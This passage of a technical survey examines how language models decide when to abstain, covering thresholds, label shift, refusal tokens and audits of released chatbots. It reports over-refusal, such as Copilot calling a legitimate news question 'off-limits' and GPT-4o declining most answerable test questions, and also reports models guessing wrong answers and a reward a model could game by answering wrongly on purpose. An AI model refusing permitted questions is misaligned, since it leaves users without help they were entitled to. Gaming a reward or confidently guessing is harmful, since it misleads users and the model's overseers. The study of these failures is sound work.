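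Their remedy sets a separate threshold for each group of questions. With two of the models, it never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on the science questions, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. Grouping also can't fully solve the problem of a changing share, because the developer doesn't know in advance which questions are unanswerable, and if a group contained only those, every answer in it would be wrong at any threshold.

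A guarantee of low risk is nearly useless if the model can meet it by answering almost nothing. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore require a minimum coverage as well as a maximum risk. Their method corrects for covariate shift by weighting each labelled example by how much more common such inputs are in real use than in the labelled data. They prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on these weights, no method can always certify both requirements when they are achievable, however much data it has.

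In 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued 583 certificates with exact weights and 8 with estimated weights, and none proved false. It issued no certificate in an attempt to transfer a guarantee from SQuAD to the news questions in NewsQA. Label shift is an easier case because the weights depend only on the share of unanswerable questions.

An older guarantee from El-Yaniv and Wiener holds however the mix changes, but it requires a strong assumption, that some rule in a known set classifies every input correctly. Their method keeps all the rules that fit the training data and answers only when those rules agree. Since the correct rule is among them, the answer is never wrong, and a change in the mix can alter only the coverage. However, for some infinite sets of rules, the method may have to abstain on every input.

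### Experiments with mixed questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, were among the first to test abstention on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained a small language model, BERT, on SQuAD 1.1, an older version of the dataset with only answerable questions. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. All the test questions were answerable, but the model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and only 18 to 48% of the others, depending on the dataset.

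When the model used its own probabilities to decide which answers to withhold, it could answer 48.2% of the questions with 80% accuracy. Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate classifier to predict whether each answer was right, using SQuAD questions and questions from a third dataset that wasn't in the test. This raised coverage to 56.1% at the same accuracy.

The best possible coverage at 80% accuracy was 74.9%, by the same kind of limit as before. The model answered about 59.9% of the questions in the mixture correctly, and 59.9 / 0.80 = 74.9. If 90% of the test questions had come from SQuAD, the limit would have been about 96%.

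The model's own probabilities worked poorly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on the two kinds of question. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. This matters little when all the questions are of one kind, since the more confident answers are still more likely to be right. In a mixture, however, the model ranks doubtful answers to unfamiliar questions alongside good answers to familiar ones. When Kamath and colleagues varied the mixture, the separate classifier helped most on mixed tests and very little on tests with only one kind of question. They changed the classifier's training mixture along with the test mixture, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a mismatch between the two.

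Neither method was good at recognising truly unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes them, the classifier scored 54.0 and the model's own probabilities scored 53.1, compared with 48.9 for always giving the more common response. A method that can estimate whether answers to answerable questions are right may therefore not help much in judging whether a question has an answer.

Liang and colleagues provide a real example of two methods swapping places. They took an image classifier that was right on 88.8% of 50,000 ordinary photos, then added 17,256 photos of things outside its 1,000 categories. These are like unanswerable questions, since any answer is wrong. They compared several confidence scores, including the gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs and a score based on the photo's distance from similar training photos. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage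 curve for each:

| Test | Share outside the categories | Gap score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 0% | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| With the added photos | 26% | 0.117 | 0.108 |
| With corrupted photos, but not the added ones | 0% | 0.048 | 0.068 |
| With both | 1.7% | 0.054 | 0.072 |

The gap score was better without the added photos, but the distance score was slightly better with them. In the much larger test with 950,000 corrupted photos, the same 17,256 photos made up only 1.7% of the total and raised the areas only a little. The gap score was still better in that test.

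Nearly two-thirds of the gap score's increase from 0.024 to 0.117 was unavoidable, because adding the photos raises the lowest possible area for this classifier from 0.007 to 0.066. The area also doesn't show where on the curve a method does well. At coverages up to 10%, the gap score was still slightly better at a share of 26%. Several other scores did badly there because some of the answers they ranked as most certain were for photos outside the categories.

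When the share of unanswerable questions is 100%, the only correct behaviour is to answer nothing. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) tested 16 methods on images unrelated to their training data. With models trained on photos of house numbers, most methods rejected nearly all the images when their thresholds were strict, but with models trained on images of tissue, all but two accepted nearly everything.

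Heng and Soh use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that the best possible confidence score ranks each input by how common such inputs are among those the model gets right, relative to those it gets wrong. Withholding the lowest-ranked answers then gives the lowest risk at any coverage.

The share affects this ranking, because it determines how many of the wrong answers are to unanswerable questions. Suppose a model trained at a share of 50% receives two questions:

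| | Chance it is unanswerable | Chance of a right answer if answerable | Overall chance of a right answer | After correcting for a share of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 60% | 95% | 38% | 81% |
| Question 2 | 10% | 50% | 45% | 49% |

At the training share of unanswerable questions, the model should withhold its answer to the first question before the second. At a share of 10%, it should do the reverse. Correcting for label shift never changes how questions rank by their chance of being unanswerable, but it can change how they rank by the chance of a right answer. A developer who only moves the threshold on the old confidence score would miss the improvement from this new ranking.

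### Re-weighting a test to another share

If label shift holds, a developer can estimate the curve at any share from a single labelled test. As in retraining, the developer weights each question by the chosen share of its class divided by that class's share in the test, then adds up the weights instead of counting questions.

In the ten-answer example, 30% of the questions were unanswerable. To re-weight the example to a share of 10%, we count each of the three unanswerable questions as 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3 of a question and each of the other seven as 0.9 / 0.7 = 9/7. The risk of answering everything then falls from 40% to 23%, and the area under the curve falls from 0.189 to 0.079.

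The real share is usually uncertain, so the developer should calculate the results for a range of shares. Suppose the dishwasher company labels 500 random customer questions and finds that 10 are unanswerable. The estimated share is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4%. The assistant's results over that range are:

| Share | Coverage | Risk | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|
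| 1% | 84.3% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 83.6% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| 4% | 82.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |

The company can predict risk and coverage well without knowing the share exactly, but abstention precision varies more than threefold.

These ranges leave out the error in t, f and e, which can matter more. This error matters most when a test with few unanswerable questions is re-weighted to a much higher share. If the company measured t = 85% on 20 unanswerable questions, the true rate could be from about 69% to 100%. That uncertainty changes the risk by less than a percentage point at a share of 2%, but at a share of 50% the risk could be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

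## Changing how often a released model abstains without retraining it

Suppose the dishwasher company has worked out that its assistant should abstain much less often. If the assistant gave each question a score, the company could move the threshold for abstaining. But a model that has learned to abstain makes the decision while generating its response, writing "I don't know" in place of an answer. It has no threshold to adjust, so the company is limited to a single point on the risk-coverage curve.

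The probability that a model writes "I don't know" could serve as the score, but it is hard to measure because a model can word an abstention in many ways and may reach it only after several sentences of reasoning.

### Why different rewards barely change coverage

Even retraining with a different reward may not help much. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* tested this with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining was −0.5, 0 or +0.5. A model that maximised its reward would answer when its chance of being right was above 25%, 50% or 75% respectively, so coverage should have varied widely. But in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions, it varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, coverage was lowest when the reward for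 abstaining was lowest, the opposite of the intended effect.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how a model can get stuck abstaining. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question, and m the average reward for answering it, with abstaining worth 0. Training changes the log-odds of answering in proportion to

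p(1 − p) × m

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no training signal to start again, even on questions it can answer correctly. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the penalty's pull back toward that model also weakens because it contains the same factor.

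If the model learned about each question separately, it would keep answering the ones it knows. It stops answering everything only if answering everything loses points on average and the questions rely on enough of the same parts of the model that training on some affects the rest. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and the model is right on 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. Answering gains an average of 0.75 points on an easy question but loses 3 on a hard one. With equal numbers of each, the hard questions have the larger effect on training, and the model stops answering both kinds.

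A high training share of unanswerable questions makes this more likely. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and the model gets 80% of answerable questions right, answering everything gains points when 10% of training questions are unanswerable but loses points when more than 37.5% are.

Che and colleagues observed the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model whose first token determined whether it answered or abstained. On 500 questions it could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter version, which they trained only once, collapsed just as fast and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

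This doesn't fully explain the TruthRL results, because those models still answered between 19% and 92% of questions. TruthRL uses GRPO, whose rescaling of rewards hid the size of the penalty in the experiments by He and colleagues. It probably also hides the size of the reward for abstaining, so rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 have nearly the same effect. But at −1, abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, so raising the reward to −0.9 creates a difference between the two that the rescaling magnifies. This would explain why coverage dropped so sharply between −1 and −0.9.

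### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues give the model an explicit decision to make before it writes. In the fine-tuning data, they put one special marker in front of every reply that declines and another in front of every reply that answers. The model learns to produce one of the two markers first and then a matching reply. Once the model is in use:

1. The model reads the question and calculates the probability of the "decline" marker.
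2. If the probability is above a threshold that the developer has set, the software inserts that marker. Otherwise it inserts the "answer" marker.
3. The model writes the rest of its reply.

The developer can try out thresholds cheaply, because finding the marker's probability takes one pass through the model and no written reply.

A variant has a separate marker for each of five kinds of request: incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmful requests. This lets the developer make the model more cautious about one kind without affecting the others much.

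Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,000 requests that the model should decline and 379 that it should answer. Adding one shared marker raised F1, which combines abstention precision with the true abstention rate (t), from 0.918 to 0.940 before they changed any threshold. With a separate marker for each kind of request, they lowered the threshold to 0.1 for the two kinds that the model declined least reliably, and F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946. They chose those thresholds on the test questions, so this second gain may be slightly too high.

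Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for the shared marker nearly doubled the false abstention rate (f) compared with separate markers, but F1 hardly changed. This is because 73% of the test consisted of requests to decline, so false abstentions had little weight. The last column estimates F1 if only 10% of requests were of that kind:

| Markers | f | F1 in the test | F1 at a share of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
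| Separate, no threshold | 11.6% | 0.935 | 0.62 |
| Separate, 0.1 for two kinds | 11.9% | 0.946 | 0.62 |
| Shared, no threshold | 13.3% | 0.940 | 0.60 |
| Shared, 0.1 | 22.8% | 0.938 | 0.48 |

A developer who chose a threshold by its F1 on this test could therefore end up with one that suits real users badly.

A developer can add a constant to the marker's raw score instead of setting a threshold. With two markers, this multiplies the odds of declining by a fixed factor, which is exactly the correction for label shift. If unanswerable questions make up 50% of the training data but 10% of real use, the constant is −ln 9, or about −2.2. Jain and colleagues used the same technique to raise the scores of two markers by 4, and F1 rose to 0.943.

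The correction works properly only if the marker's probability is calibrated. For the shared marker, the predicted rate of declining differed from the actual rate by 27 percentage points on average. Making the probabilities less extreme reduced the average difference to 23 points. A company would do better to choose the threshold using labelled questions from its own customers.

The marker also doesn't fully control the reply. After the "answer" marker, the model still declined 46 of 323 requests. In a separate experiment with questions about dates and recent events, f was at least about 35% at every threshold, because the model had also learned from ordinary conversations in its training data to decline.

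### Answering first and deciding afterwards

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and let a separate step decide which answers to show. The version in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, called TAPS, starts with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. A confidence estimator then scores each answer, and the system withholds those below a threshold. The study compared four estimators:

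- the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer
- the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true
- semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers and measures how much their meanings vary
- a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right

To compare TAPS with models trained to abstain, the study set its threshold to give the same coverage as each of those models. It also separated two ways of reducing risk, which are giving better answers and choosing better which ones to withhold. Suppose a model originally gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After abstention training, it abstains on 300 questions, 250 of which it used to get wrong. On the other 700, it corrects 50 old mistakes and makes 15 new ones. That leaves 400 − 250 − 50 + 15 = 115 wrong answers, a risk of 16.4%. In general,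 at coverage c,

risk = r₀ / c − A − D × (1 − c) / c

Here r₀ is the original fraction of wrong answers (40%). A is the net number of corrected mistakes divided by the number of questions answered, or 35 / 700 = 5%. D is the fraction of abstentions on questions the model used to get wrong, or 250 / 300 = 83%.

Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, D was 84.3% for TruthRL, 84.6% for the original model with semantic entropy, and 59.5% for the original model with average log-probability. TruthRL was therefore no better than a good estimator at choosing when to abstain. Its advantage was in A, which averaged 5.1%, because it had also learned to answer better.

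TAPS combines that improvement in answering with the separate estimator. With the probe, its risk at the same coverage was on average 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. It beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but the average gain came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5 points lower, and it was slightly worse on the other two models. The stronger argument for TAPS is that it matches TruthRL while letting the company choose any coverage.

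An estimator added to a model that already abstains, such as one trained with TruthRL, can only withhold more answers, because the model writes no answer when it abstains. That would help a company whose users ask more unanswerable questions than it expected, but the dishwasher assistant already abstains on too many questions that the manual answers.

The estimator may need updating along with the model. Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe degraded less because a new one was fitted to each trained model.

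Che and colleagues recommend a related method, in which the model learns to answer and to estimate its confidence at the same time. The reward for confidence is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With this reward alone, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence earns 0.76 on average, but one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% earns 1. Adding 2 points for each correct answer fixes this by raising the first model's average to 1.56. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

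### Instructions and stated confidence targets

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. An instruction to say "I don't know" can have a large effect. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with that instruction in half of the prompts. When they tested it on unanswerable questions without the instruction, its accuracy fell to zero. The model had probably almost never abstained during training when the instruction was missing, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question.

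This makes the instruction an on-off switch. To get finer control, a developer can state a confidence threshold, such as "answer only if your probability of being correct is greater than 0.85". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested this with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, in three ways. The first simply put the threshold in the prompt. The second also trained the model by reinforcement learning with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The third used a selector, a fine-tuned copy of the model that estimated whether each answer was right. The table gives coverage on the same 200 trivia questions:

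| Stated threshold | Prompt only | Reinforcement learning | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 78.0% | 29.8% | 45.7% |
| 0.75 | 78.0% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| 0.90 | 75.5% | 26.5% | 10.3% |
| 0.95 | 75.0% | 24.5% | 1.3% |

Reinforcement learning made the model abstain far more often, but at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold. In a larger test with thresholds not used in training, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only 2.0 points. Coverage fell by 2.2 points in another version of the model, whose training reward ignored the stated threshold.

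Prompts may work better when the model states its confidence before deciding. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), several models without special training did adjust their abstentions to a stated threshold. They chose an answer to a multiple-choice question, then rated their confidence before answering or abstaining. Qwen3-14B, by contrast, had to reply at once with either a short answer or an abstention. The question formats also differed, so the order of steps may not fully explain the difference in results.

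Wu, Liu and colleagues had similar trouble training a model to follow thresholds in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They drew a random threshold for each training question and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match, but the abstention rate barely changed with the threshold. The model abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where it should always have answered. They had more success training it to state its confidence with each answer and applying the threshold afterwards.

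By changing GRPO, He and colleagues were able to train a single model to respond to different accuracy targets. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of the model's answers, averaged over eight tests, rose from about 68% to 81%. Because accuracy fell short of the highest target, a company that asked for 90% would need to check the accuracy it got.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed abstention without altering the prompt. They took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They used the difference between the two groups' average internal activations as a direction for confidence. Adding this direction to the activations on new questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. A developer can vary how much of the direction to add or subtract, but that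 amount doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so it would need tuning on labelled questions.

### Cost, access and range

The remedies differ most in what the company must be able to do to the model:

| Remedy | Access needed | Main cost | Control shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with another abstention reward | Training | One full run for each setting | Under 5 points of coverage in 8 of 9 cases |
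| Refusal tokens | Fine-tuning and token probabilities | One fine-tuning run | Adjustable t and f, but some abstentions remain |
| Probe | Internal activations | A labelled set of answers | Any coverage |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers | Ten extra answers per question | Nearly any coverage |
| Threshold in the prompt | None | None | 3 points of coverage in Qwen3-14B |
| Training to follow targets | Training | One full run | Coverage from about 81% to 51% |
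| Adding a confidence direction | Internal activations | About 50 example questions | More or less abstention |

A company that reaches its model only through another firm's service can use prompts or semantic entropy, provided the model will answer every question when asked. A company with the model's weights has better options. Training a selector can also be quick. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, each selector took about 40 minutes to train on one machine, compared with about two hours for each reinforcement learning run, though preparing the selectors' training answers took more time.

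### Changed coverage and a changed share

These studies changed a threshold, a target or a prompt and measured the effect on a fixed set of questions. None of them held a model fixed and varied only the share of unanswerable questions. In the tests of TAPS and the selector, every question had an answer, so "unanswerable" meant only that the model didn't know the answer. An estimator that works well in those tests may still miss questions that rest on a false premise or that a manual doesn't cover.

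The closest test comes from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, which calibrated the selector on trivia and then used it unchanged on Google searches from Natural Questions. These were much harder for the model. With the threshold in the prompt, 43% of its trivia answers were wrong, compared with 74% of its answers to the searches. The selector's risk rose as well:

| Threshold | Risk on trivia | Risk on searches | Risk predicted from the change in share |
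|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 16.2% | 45.7% | 42% |
| 0.85 | 11.3% | 33.8% | 33% |

The last column applies the label-shift formula to the odds that an answer is right, using the 43% and 74% as rough estimates of the share of answers that were wrong before selection. The larger share of questions the model couldn't answer is enough to explain most of the extra risk. Something else must also have changed, because the selector showed answers to fewer searches than the formula predicts. At a threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of the answers shown should have been wrong, so a company that relied on the trivia calibration would have had more than twice the errors it had planned for.

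## Over-refusal and under-refusal after release

Most of the results so far come from small models that researchers trained themselves. Released models and products also abstain on too many answerable questions (over-refusal) or answer too many unanswerable ones (under-refusal). Outsiders can count these mistakes, but it is much harder to show that a mismatch in shares caused them.

### Tests of released models

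*RefusalBench* started with 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with a passage containing the answer. All the leading models in the study could answer them correctly. Language models then altered the question or the passage, for example by adding a contradiction or removing a necessary fact. The changes were mild, medium or severe, and only the mild ones left the question answerable. The 1,600 altered questions are split about equally among the three levels, so about two-thirds are unanswerable.

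GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, so its true abstention rate (t) was 95.7%. But it also abstained on over 60% of the answerable ones. If its false abstention rate (f) was 60%, about 76% of its abstentions on the test were correct. That figure would fall to 15% if 10% of questions were unanswerable, and to 3% if 2% were.

GPT-4o's f would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the answerable questions in this test are like contrast examples, with small flaws that a careful reader can resolve. The instructions also required each model to either answer or give a code for a particular kind of refusal, which may have encouraged abstention.

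The bell-curve model from the dishwasher example gives a rough estimate of GPT-4o's caution. GPT-4o's t and f match a threshold that would be best if about 81% of questions were unanswerable and both errors were equally bad. The extra caution does little harm on the test, where 67% of questions are unanswerable. GPT-4o makes the wrong decision on about 23% of the test questions, compared with 21% at the best threshold. But if 10% of questions in real use were unanswerable, its threshold would make sense only if an invented answer were about 38 times as bad as a needless abstention. A high share of unanswerable questions in training could have produced this threshold, but so could a heavy penalty for wrong answers.

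Models that answered fewer unanswerable questions tended to abstain on more answerable ones, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates. This suggests that the models differ both in their thresholds for abstaining and in how well they recognise unanswerable questions.

The main score in *RefusalBench* is stricter than t because the model must also give the right reason for abstaining. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 73.0%, but it scored only 36.1% on a second test that supplied several documents with each question. Models answered many more of the unanswerable questions in the second test, but some of the failures were abstentions for the wrong reason, so the low scores overstate under-refusal.

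On AbstentionBench, by contrast, GPT-4o was one of the two best models on average. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on t, averaged over 20 datasets, because they found that abstention precision was generally high. But precision depends on the share of unanswerable questions. That share is 50% in the three datasets they made from maths and science questions, because they paired each answerable question with an unanswerable copy. The same models could have low precision in real use if unanswerable questions are rarer there.

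Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. On average, the two reasoning models tested abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often than the ordinary models they were built from. Their step-by-step reasoning often included statements of doubt, but their final answers were definite.

A low share of unanswerable questions in training may be part of the cause, since reasoning training mostly uses problems with clear answers. A model that never sees an unanswerable problem in training may abstain less afterwards, as in the maths experiment by Shi and colleagues. But letting the reasoning models think for longer also tended to reduce abstention. The training share can't explain that, because the models hadn't changed.

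### Guessing when a model lacks the answer

The models in those two tests date from 2025 or earlier. For recent ones, the best figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version of its factual test. It reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

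| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The figures for the two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only selected users had access to the two Google models when Artificial Analysis first reported on them in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

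The denominator of this rate is every question the model did not answer correctly, so each model is measured on a different set. A model that abstained on everything would score a perfect 0%. The rate therefore does not measure over-refusal, and Argon, which scored 4%, may have abstained on many questions it could have answered.

Carbon's results show how much this could matter. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus wrong ones, was 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 37%. If all 37% were abstentions and Carbon knew the answer to a quarter of those questions, its f would be about 14%. It would also have answered about 14% of the questions it did not know, more than the published rate of 11%, because abstentions on known questions lower that rate.

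A more accurate model can also guess more often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered 22% incorrectly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon would still be the better choice on these questions if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

The rate can change quickly between models from one company. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. With the dishwasher assistant's bell curves, raising the share of unanswerable questions in training could cause a drop this large on its own, but only if the share rose from, say, 5% to about 48%. A change in rewards could have the same effect. The new version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't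 necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have started guessing more again.

Developers have some reason to lower this rate. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its overall index of model quality on accuracy on this test and 5% on avoiding hallucinations. For a model with Carbon's results, an extra answer raises the index only if its chance of being right is at least about 58%.

### What would show that a mismatch was the cause

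Suppose customers complain that the dishwasher assistant says "I don't know" too often. To show that a mismatch in shares is responsible, the company needs three things:

- **The training share.** The company chose this itself, at 50%.
- **The real share.** A labelled random sample of customers' questions puts it at about 2%.
- **Stable t and f.** On customers' questions, the two rates should be close to the 85% and 15% from the original test.

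The mismatch must also be in the right direction, which for over-refusal means a training share above the real one.

The third requirement rules out a change in the questions. For example, if f had doubled since the test, the assistant would abstain too often even if the shares of unanswerable questions matched.

The company could then test the diagnosis by adjusting the threshold for a 2% share of unanswerable questions. If the model's scores are calibrated, needless abstentions should fall from 147 per 1,000 questions to about 2. If 80 remained, something else would have to be causing them, such as a filter that blocks certain topics.

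Outsiders can rarely do any of this. None of the studies of released models and products described here reported the share of unanswerable questions in training or measured t and f on a random sample of users' questions.

### Nonsense questions in search

In 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, above search results for everyone in the US. People soon shared absurd examples. In one well-known case, the summary answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" as though eating rocks were sensible. Google should have rejected the premise or shown no summary.

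At first sight, this looks like a change in the share of unanswerable questions after release. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, practically nobody had searched for that question before the screenshots spread. Google had tested the feature on samples of typical searches and some live traffic before launch, but afterward it saw new nonsense searches that seemed designed to produce errors.

However, Google's account points more to an unfamiliar kind of question. Few web pages seriously discuss eating rocks, and the system relied on a satirical article that a geology software company had republished. The system would probably have made the same mistake before launch if anyone had asked it about eating rocks. Such questions also probably made up a tiny share of searches. If they rose from one search in a million to one in 10,000, the overall share of unanswerable questions would rise by only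 about 0.01 percentage points, too little to justify changing the threshold for every search.

Google also made more specific changes than adjusting a threshold. It improved its detection of nonsense searches, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and restricted overviews for types of search where they had not been helpful. The screenshots can't establish how common the failures were, because people shared the strangest ones and faked others.

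The argument about rare questions came up again two years later. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories. Half the questions asked neutrally whether something had happened, and half assumed it had. Six popular chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time on average. Search engine summaries did worse, and Google responded that such questions are "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

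Google's objection applies to how often users see these errors, but not to how the products respond when someone asks such a question. A more serious limitation is that every question was about a false story, so a chatbot that denied everything would have got a perfect score. The test therefore can't measure over-refusal.

Search engines can also abstain by showing no summary. Google showed summaries for 27 of the 30 questions. Microsoft's Bing showed them for fewer than half, but most of those still failed to correct the false story. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed on, Bing no longer showed summaries for them.

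### Chatbots that decline less often

NewsGuard has tested chatbots every month on false claims in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. They repeated false claims almost twice as often in August 2025 as they had a year earlier. NewsGuard describes this as a trade-off in which chatbots that search the web answer more questions but repeat more falsehoods.

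The monthly figures only partly support this:

| Month | Declined to answer | Repeated the false claim | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the chatbots declined to answer much less often in July 2025 than a year earlier but repeated false claims only slightly more often. The large increase in repeated false claims came in a single month, when the rate of declining fell by only 5 percentage points. Euronews (2025) reports that the August 2025 audit used only ten false claims, so one month's results may depend heavily on which claims NewsGuard chose.

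Over the year, the share of replies that corrected the false claim rose by 14 percentage points, and the share that repeated it rose by 17. NewsGuard (2025) counted any reply that did not correct the claim as a failure, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved therefore depends on how much worse it is to repeat a falsehood than to say nothing.

These figures also don't measure abstention alone. For each claim, NewsGuard wrote a neutral prompt, a leading one that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious one meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. If the earlier audit used the same mix, a third of its prompts were malicious, and refusals of harmful requests could account for nearly all of the 31%.

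A mismatch in shares doesn't explain the change well, because every audit consisted entirely of false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had given the chatbots access to the web and updated them to answer more prompts instead of declining. Declining is right when a chatbot has no way to check a story from last week, but with web access it may find the answer, so some of the fall in declining was probably an improvement.

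A study that used real people's questions found a similar fall in the refusal rate. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main set of 30 questions came from audiences, and broadcasters could add their own. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports that the assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study.

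This puts an upper limit on how often the assistants refused unanswerable questions, even though the study didn't count them. If 2% of the questions had no good answer, the assistants refused at most 17 of about 62, or 27%. If the share was 10%, they refused at most about 5%. Their t could be higher than this, because a reply such as "nobody knows yet" would probably count as an answer.

Such a reply may well have been right for some of the questions. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had tried to fill a gap with explanation when it should have said "we don't know".

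Refusals and errors both fell between the two rounds of the BBC's part of the study. The first round had 13 refusals, 12 of them from Gemini, and the second had one. The share of replies with serious accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round mostly used paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones. But it suggests that better models or better search can reduce both refusals and errors, whereas moving a refusal threshold normally reduces one and increases the other.

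### Answerable questions that assistants declined

The EBU study also documented over-refusal. A journalist at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor in a small town was accused of abusing patients. NRK had covered the story intensively, but Copilot replied that the topic was "off-limits". In a companion guide, the EBU says that companies' safeguards generally cause such refusals.

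Copilot refused a legitimate question here, but this shouldn't be counted as a false abstention because the reply contained no statement that Copilot lacked an answer. A rule against certain topics would block the question regardless of the share of unanswerable questions in training, and correcting the model's abstention threshold wouldn't remove the rule.

A reply from Gemini is a better example of a false abstention. After their spacecraft malfunctioned, two NASA astronauts spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that this was a misconception and suggested that the user might have been confused by science fiction films. The Finnish broadcaster Yle got a similar reply.

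Too many false-premise questions in training could make a model this suspicious, but outdated information is at least as likely an explanation. The astronauts had returned by the time the journalists asked, and Gemini told RTP that nobody was currently stranded. Assistants in the study often confused past and present, and several named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death. Two replies are also too few to show how often Gemini rejects valid questions.

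### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different, so a developer with access to the model could test them:

| Explanation | What the developer should see | Case it may fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched shares | t and f match the original test, and correcting the threshold removes most of the excess errors | GPT-4o's caution, if its training share was high |
| Search access | The same model declines less often on the same questions when search is on | News chatbots from 2024 to 2025 |
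| Product policy | Refusals follow the topic, even when the answer is easy to find | Copilot and the Frosta case |
| Rewards for guessing | Changing the reward changes abstention while the training share stays the same | Reasoning models |
| Unfamiliar questions | t or f changes for some kinds of question but not others | AI Overviews |

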